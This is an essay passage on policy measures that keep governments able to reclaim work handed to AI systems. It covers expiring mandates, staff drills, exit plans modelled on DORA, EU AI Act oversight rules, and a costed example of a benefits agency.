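Most laws last until somebody repeals them, so an AI system with a permanent mandate would keep its powers even if the legislature never reviewed them. If the mandate expires, the legislature has to decide whether to renew it. Britain has treated its army this way since 1689, when the Bill of Rights banned a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Parliament now has to pass a new Armed Forces Act every five years and approve an order in each year between, or the legal basis for military discipline lapses.

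The renewals require little except parliamentary time, and they give members a regular chance to change the terms. They have also become routine, because nobody seriously considers doing without an army. Votes on an AI mandate could become routine too. If no officials are left who can pay pensions, legislators will renew the mandate because refusing would stop the pensions. Separate mandates for tax, pensions and schools, expiring in different years, would at least let a parliament refuse one without stopping the whole state.

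A written exit condition helps if the people who want the handback can meet it themselves, as Washington, D.C., did by balancing four budgets. The condition could be that officials decide 95% of a sample of cases correctly within eight weeks. It should not require them to outperform the AI, since they may never be able to. The government could also write conditions that halt further delegation, such as the number of trained staff falling below a minimum. Bosnia's experience suggests that an auditor who neither runs nor sells the AI should measure whether these conditions are met.

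Somebody also needs the power to revoke the mandate. Flint's council voted to change the city's water supply and found that its vote had no effect. A legislature or independent commission would need the legal right to suspend an AI system, and also the passwords, a current copy of the data, a budget and a few dozen specialists who don't depend on the supplier for information. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, warns in a guide to cloud services that a provider can technically cut off any customer at any time, and can do it in a way that leaves neither the customer nor a rival provider able to resume the service (ECB, 2025). An AI supplier with that ability could stop a government's work if the government used its legal right to dismiss it.

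### Keeping people in practice

The cheapest way to preserve expertise is to pay former officials a retainer and call them back for refresher courses. This works for perhaps ten or twenty years, until most of them are too old. By then, a government needs people who learned the job after AI took it over.

An agency could reserve a fixed share of its work for people without AI. In the Kyungpook simulation, people who had to do 20% of tasks unaided still lost more than half of their capability. But that model gives everyone the same small amount of practice. An agency with enough unaided work for 40 full-time officials could give it all to 40 people, who would stay fully practised, or spread it over 400, who might all lose skill. Concentrating the work seems better, provided that people rotate through the team and it isn't used as a place to put staff nobody else wants.

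Beginners need easy cases, which are also the ones an agency is most likely to automate. If people get only the cases the AI can't handle, recruits have to start with the hardest work. To train successors to its experienced staff, an agency therefore has to give trainees some easy cases, even though they will be slower and make more mistakes than the software. It also has to stop them from asking a chatbot for the answers.

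Regular tests would show whether these safeguards are working, but the results are easy to misread. In Heydari's example, performance with AI falls from 90 to 85 while unaided performance falls from 80 to 70. The benefit of using AI appears to grow from 10 points to 15, even though both scores have fallen. An agency should therefore compare unaided work with a fixed standard rather than with AI-assisted work.

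The tests also have to be large. To compare accuracy in two years, an agency needs roughly this many cases in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real decline. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680 cases a year, and a test of 50 cases would usually miss it.

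### The precedent of manual flying

Airlines have the most developed rules for keeping people able to do what a machine normally does. In the United States, an airline pilot who has not made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days has to requalify before carrying passengers. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration warned that errors in manual flying were increasing and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload was low. Since March 2019 it has also required airlines to train pilots in simulators to fly departures and arrivals by hand and to cope with unreliable airspeed readings.

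These rules require simulator time and instructors, which airlines can afford because a crash costs far more. It is hard to know how much the rules have helped, because fatal airline accidents are rare and aircraft and procedures improved over the same years.

Enforcement has also been weak. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in January 2016 that the FAA could not readily determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Much of the required practice also concerns handling the aircraft, a skill Casner's pilots had not lost. A ministry could make the same mistake by testing whether officials can calculate a pension, which is easy to mark, but not whether they can tell which of two witnesses is lying.

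### Records, rules and drills

An official must be able to read a case to take it over. Each file should give the facts, the rule and the reason for the decision in ordinary language, and the government should keep a copy outside the supplier's system. Storage is cheap, but it is harder to deal with a rule too complicated for anyone to apply, even with a perfect file.

Elections are a useful precedent. In 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court held that voters must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge, and ruled that the voting machines used in 2005 had not met that standard. A year earlier, the Netherlands had decided to give up the machines most of its voters used, after campaigners showed how insecure they were. It went back to paper and red pencils without much difficulty, because a volunteer can learn to count ballots in an evening.

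Kulveit and colleagues propose a similar standard for AI in general, requiring its output to be understandable enough for people to deal with law and public institutions on their own. But simple rules fit unusual cases badly, so a benefit formula with twelve exceptions will treat some families less fairly than one with two thousand.

Drills show whether people can use the records. Ukraine's electricity crews could restore power by hand partly because they already knew how. Ireland's hospitals had rehearsed for failures lasting hours, but then faced one that lasted months. A tax office could turn off its AI for a day, then for a week, and eventually without warning. A week's shutdown every year would reduce the system's annual output by at most about 2%. Staff could cheat by letting work pile up until the system comes back, so the office should count how many decisions people completed and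 how many were wrong.

### Exit plans for banks

The European Union already requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to plan how they would leave their technology suppliers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, firms must be able to end a contract without disrupting their business, breaking regulations or giving customers a worse service (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022). They need documented exit plans, which they must test sufficiently and review periodically. They must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house.

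The ECB's guide, which is not legally binding, describes what a good plan contains:

- the main stages, the tasks and skills involved, and rough estimates of time and cost, all ready before the system goes live;
- a contract that gives the bank enough notice and a transition period long enough to carry out the plan;
- an up-to-date list of other suppliers that could do the work;
- a walkthrough to check that the available staff can do the tasks assigned to them, with periodic tests of the most critical steps;
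- a review by someone who did not write the plan.

Before DORA applied, large banks relied heavily on suppliers they could not easily leave. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that 82% of the critical functions they had outsourced were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier, up from 80% a year earlier. Banks would also find 95% of those difficult or impossible to take back themselves, so about 78% of outsourced critical functions could not easily be moved or taken back. Half of the money went to 30 suppliers. The figures are from the end of 2023, so they can't show whether DORA works, but they do show how dependent well-resourced firms will become when planning an exit is mainly left to them.

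Ministries could adopt the same rules through their contracts. This would require planning and testing, and probably higher prices, since suppliers charge less to customers who can't leave. But a bank can satisfy DORA by replacing one software company with another. A government that switched suppliers every five years for half a century could avoid depending on any one of them and still end up with nobody who could decide a case. It would also need an exit plan for returning the work to people.

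### Elections, appeals and taxes

Citizens have little reason to care who governs if voting no longer affects what the AI does. A new government should be able to change the system's instructions within a fixed period, say three months, without asking the supplier's permission. That would make policy less stable, and some changes would be foolish. This power would also do little good if ministers asked the AI which instructions to give.

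Appeals preserve legitimacy, and they also preserve skill because the officials who hear them practise on disputed cases. EU data protection law already lets people demand human intervention in some fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. But it is hard to tell whether reviewers are careful. If they uphold 99% of the AI's decisions, the AI may be very good or the reviewers may not be reading the files. An agency could test reviewers by mixing in invented cases with known errors and counting how many they catch. Appeals are also expensive, and an office can fall behind on them, as the Dutch backlog of objections shows.

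Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing income from AI and using some of the money to subsidise human participation in important sectors. But they also argue that a state has less reason to respond to its citizens when it doesn't need their taxes, so a tax on AI income could weaken the public's influence over the government.

Todd Moss, a development economist, proposed a possible way around this for countries with oil. The state would pay the revenue directly to citizens and then tax part of it back, so that people would notice how much the government took. Alaska has done the first part since 1982, paying residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 its governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. People complained loudly, which was roughly the reaction Moss wanted. But the money came from the state, which could cut the payments,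 so the government did not depend on its citizens as it would if they had earned the money themselves.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has the best-known legal requirement for human control. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

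- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it in any particular case;
- stop the system safely.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation using the system must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in the job.

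These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force that July and postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the new dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards were not ready. Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

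Even when the rules apply, an agency could comply fully and still lose the ability to do the work. Under Article 14, an overseer needs to know when to press the stop button, but nobody has to be able to decide the next case without the system. AccComp's accountants were legally responsible for their reports during the years when they forgot how to prepare them. A very reliable system makes this problem worse, because its overseers rarely see errors and get little practice correcting them.

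Under the Act, an organisation that has reason to think its system poses a serious risk must suspend it without undue delay, but the two articles do not require it to keep enough staff to do the work by hand. An agency with a million claimants and six overseers would have to either break the law or stop payments. Organisations also need only keep a system's logs for six months, which is far too short for a recovery like the Dutch one.

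The article comes closest to preserving a human skill in its rule on identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although police and border authorities are exempt where the law considers this disproportionate. A similar rule for a sample of benefit decisions would keep some officials practised at making them.

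### Frimpong's checklist for withdrawal

Frimpong proposes a thirteen-step checklist for organisations that stop using an AI system. Each step has documents that an auditor could ask to see. The organisation first records why it is withdrawing the system and preserves the system's outputs, logs and data. It then compares what the system was meant to do with what people used it for, and reviews errors and near misses.

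In the middle steps, the organisation looks for what the system has left behind. It checks its records for contaminated data and its procedures for any that still assume the AI is in place. It interviews staff, reviews the quality of their decisions and identifies gaps in their training. It also examines complaints to learn who was harmed and whether people still trust the organisation. It then sets up a way to challenge old decisions, names an officer responsible for the remaining problems, makes repairs, explains publicly what happened and archives the lessons.

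An organisation that follows these steps honestly will produce strong evidence that could be used to sue it, so Frimpong doubts that many would volunteer. Governments could require the checklist in contracts or licences, and protect people who report mistakes in good faith, as aviation does. Frimpong expects that without this protection, the organisations that adopt the checklist will be those with the least to hide.

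The checklist is an untested proposal. After a long delegation, an agency that waits until it withdraws the AI to assess its staff's skills may find that it has no skilled staff left. Assessing them every year while the system is still running would give the agency time to train people if skills were lacking.

### Can safeguards survive competition?

Almost all of these measures make government slower or more expensive, and Kulveit and colleagues think this will undermine them. The more value a restriction sacrifices, the more people gain by getting around it. An agency might keep its human reviewers but give each of them thirty seconds per file. If only some countries adopt such measures, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, though perhaps important ones.

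Some evidence supports the doubt that such safeguards will last. Banks kept growing more dependent on their suppliers even as regulators worried about it, and the EU postponed its oversight rules before they took effect. A safeguard will probably not last if it needs every finance minister for forty years to resist an easy saving.

Competition does not always erode safeguards, however. Airlines compete on price, but they all put at least two pilots in a large passenger jet because regulators require it. DORA applies to all banks in the EU, so none of them gains an advantage by skipping its exit plan. The problem is harder between countries, which have no regulator above them. But a country is very unlikely to lose a war or an export market because people decided a tenth of its pension claims. Safeguards are likely to last longest in work like this and to fail first in military planning, where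 a slower human decision could be fatal.

Some safeguards also offset part of their cost, even if nobody ever wants a handback. Drills and trained staff are useful in a cyberattack, and a ministry that can change suppliers can bargain over the price. A finance minister may find these benefits a better reason to keep funding the safeguards than a danger forty years away.

A temporary safeguard can also preserve skills beyond its own lifetime. If it keeps recruitment going for 25 years and then fails, the country still has mid-career staff who know the work, and it has another few decades to reverse the delegation.

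Kulveit and colleagues would rather strengthen human influence directly, for example through faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. These measures might cost less and hold up better under competition. But having an AI delegate argue with the government's AI doesn't teach a citizen to do the work of either system.

### A benefits agency that keeps a tenth of its cases

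Suppose an agency decides 200,000 benefit claims a year. A caseworker working without AI needs three hours per claim and has 1,500 hours a year for casework, enough for 500 claims. Every five caseworkers need one more person to supervise, train and test them. Each employee costs €70,000 a year including overheads, and AI costs €10 per claim including oversight. These figures are invented for illustration.

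The agency gives 10% of claims to caseworkers who decide them without AI. The AI also decides those claims so that the agency can correct mistakes before they hurt anyone, but caseworkers see its answer only after committing to their own.

| | People decide everything | People decide 10% | AI decides everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 400 | 40 | 0 |
| Supervisors, trainers and testers | 80 | 8 | 0 |
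| Staff cost | €33.6 million | €3.36 million | 0 |
| AI cost | 0 | €2 million | €2 million |
| Total | €33.6 million | €5.36 million | €2 million |

An agency that keeps the human team still gets 89% of the savings from full automation. But it costs 2.7 times as much as an agency without the team, and a budget office will make that comparison. If the AI's price fell to €1 per claim, the ratio would rise to about 18, even though the team would still cost €3.36 million.

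That is about €17 per claim, or 0.2% of benefits if the average claim pays €8,000 a year. Comparing the team's decisions with the AI's might recover some of this cost by exposing errors, since overpayments alone are about 3% of benefit spending in Britain. But a much smaller sample would expose most of the same errors, so the main reason to pay 40 caseworkers is to have staff who can decide claims if humans take the work back.

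Suppose the government wants all the work back. Each trained caseworker can teach three recruits by giving up half their own casework. Recruits work at half speed and qualify after a year.

| Year of the handback | Trained at the start | Recruits | Claims people can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 120 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 160 | 240 | 120,000 |
| 3 | 400 | 0 | 200,000 |

Having human caseworkers handle a tenth of the cases is enough for a planned handback but not for a sudden one. In a planned handback, the AI handles the remaining claims until the agency is fully staffed after two years, and nobody waits longer than usual. If the AI stops overnight, the agency falls behind by 240,000 claims, more than a year's work. It would have to continue existing payments automatically and give new claims a quick provisional check. At 36 minutes per check, the 40 caseworkers could check 100,000 claims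 in a year, half the normal number.

An agency that had kept no team, and could find only five competent people elsewhere, would need four years to reach 400 caseworkers under the same assumptions, including that people can teach after one year in the job. The gap between the two agencies widens if people need three years' experience before they can teach. The agency that starts with 40 caseworkers then takes three years to reach 400, and the one that starts with five takes seven.

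A random tenth of claims gives the staff who decide them a fair picture of the work, but they would see a situation that arises once in 10,000 claims only about twice a year. The agency could choose 18,000 claims at random and use the other 2,000 for rare and difficult ones. It would also need a deadline for the human decisions, because claimants chosen at random could reasonably object to waiting longer than their neighbours.

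The team would probably lose its funding long before anyone needed it, unless the law fixed its share of the work and an outside auditor published its test results. Even then, a government could weaken it by letting the rules become more complicated. If new exceptions raised the time per claim from three hours to six, the same 40 caseworkers could handle only 5% of claims, and a full handback would require 800 caseworkers. The agency should therefore publish the hours per claim every year, so that legislators can see when they are writing rules that people can no longer apply.
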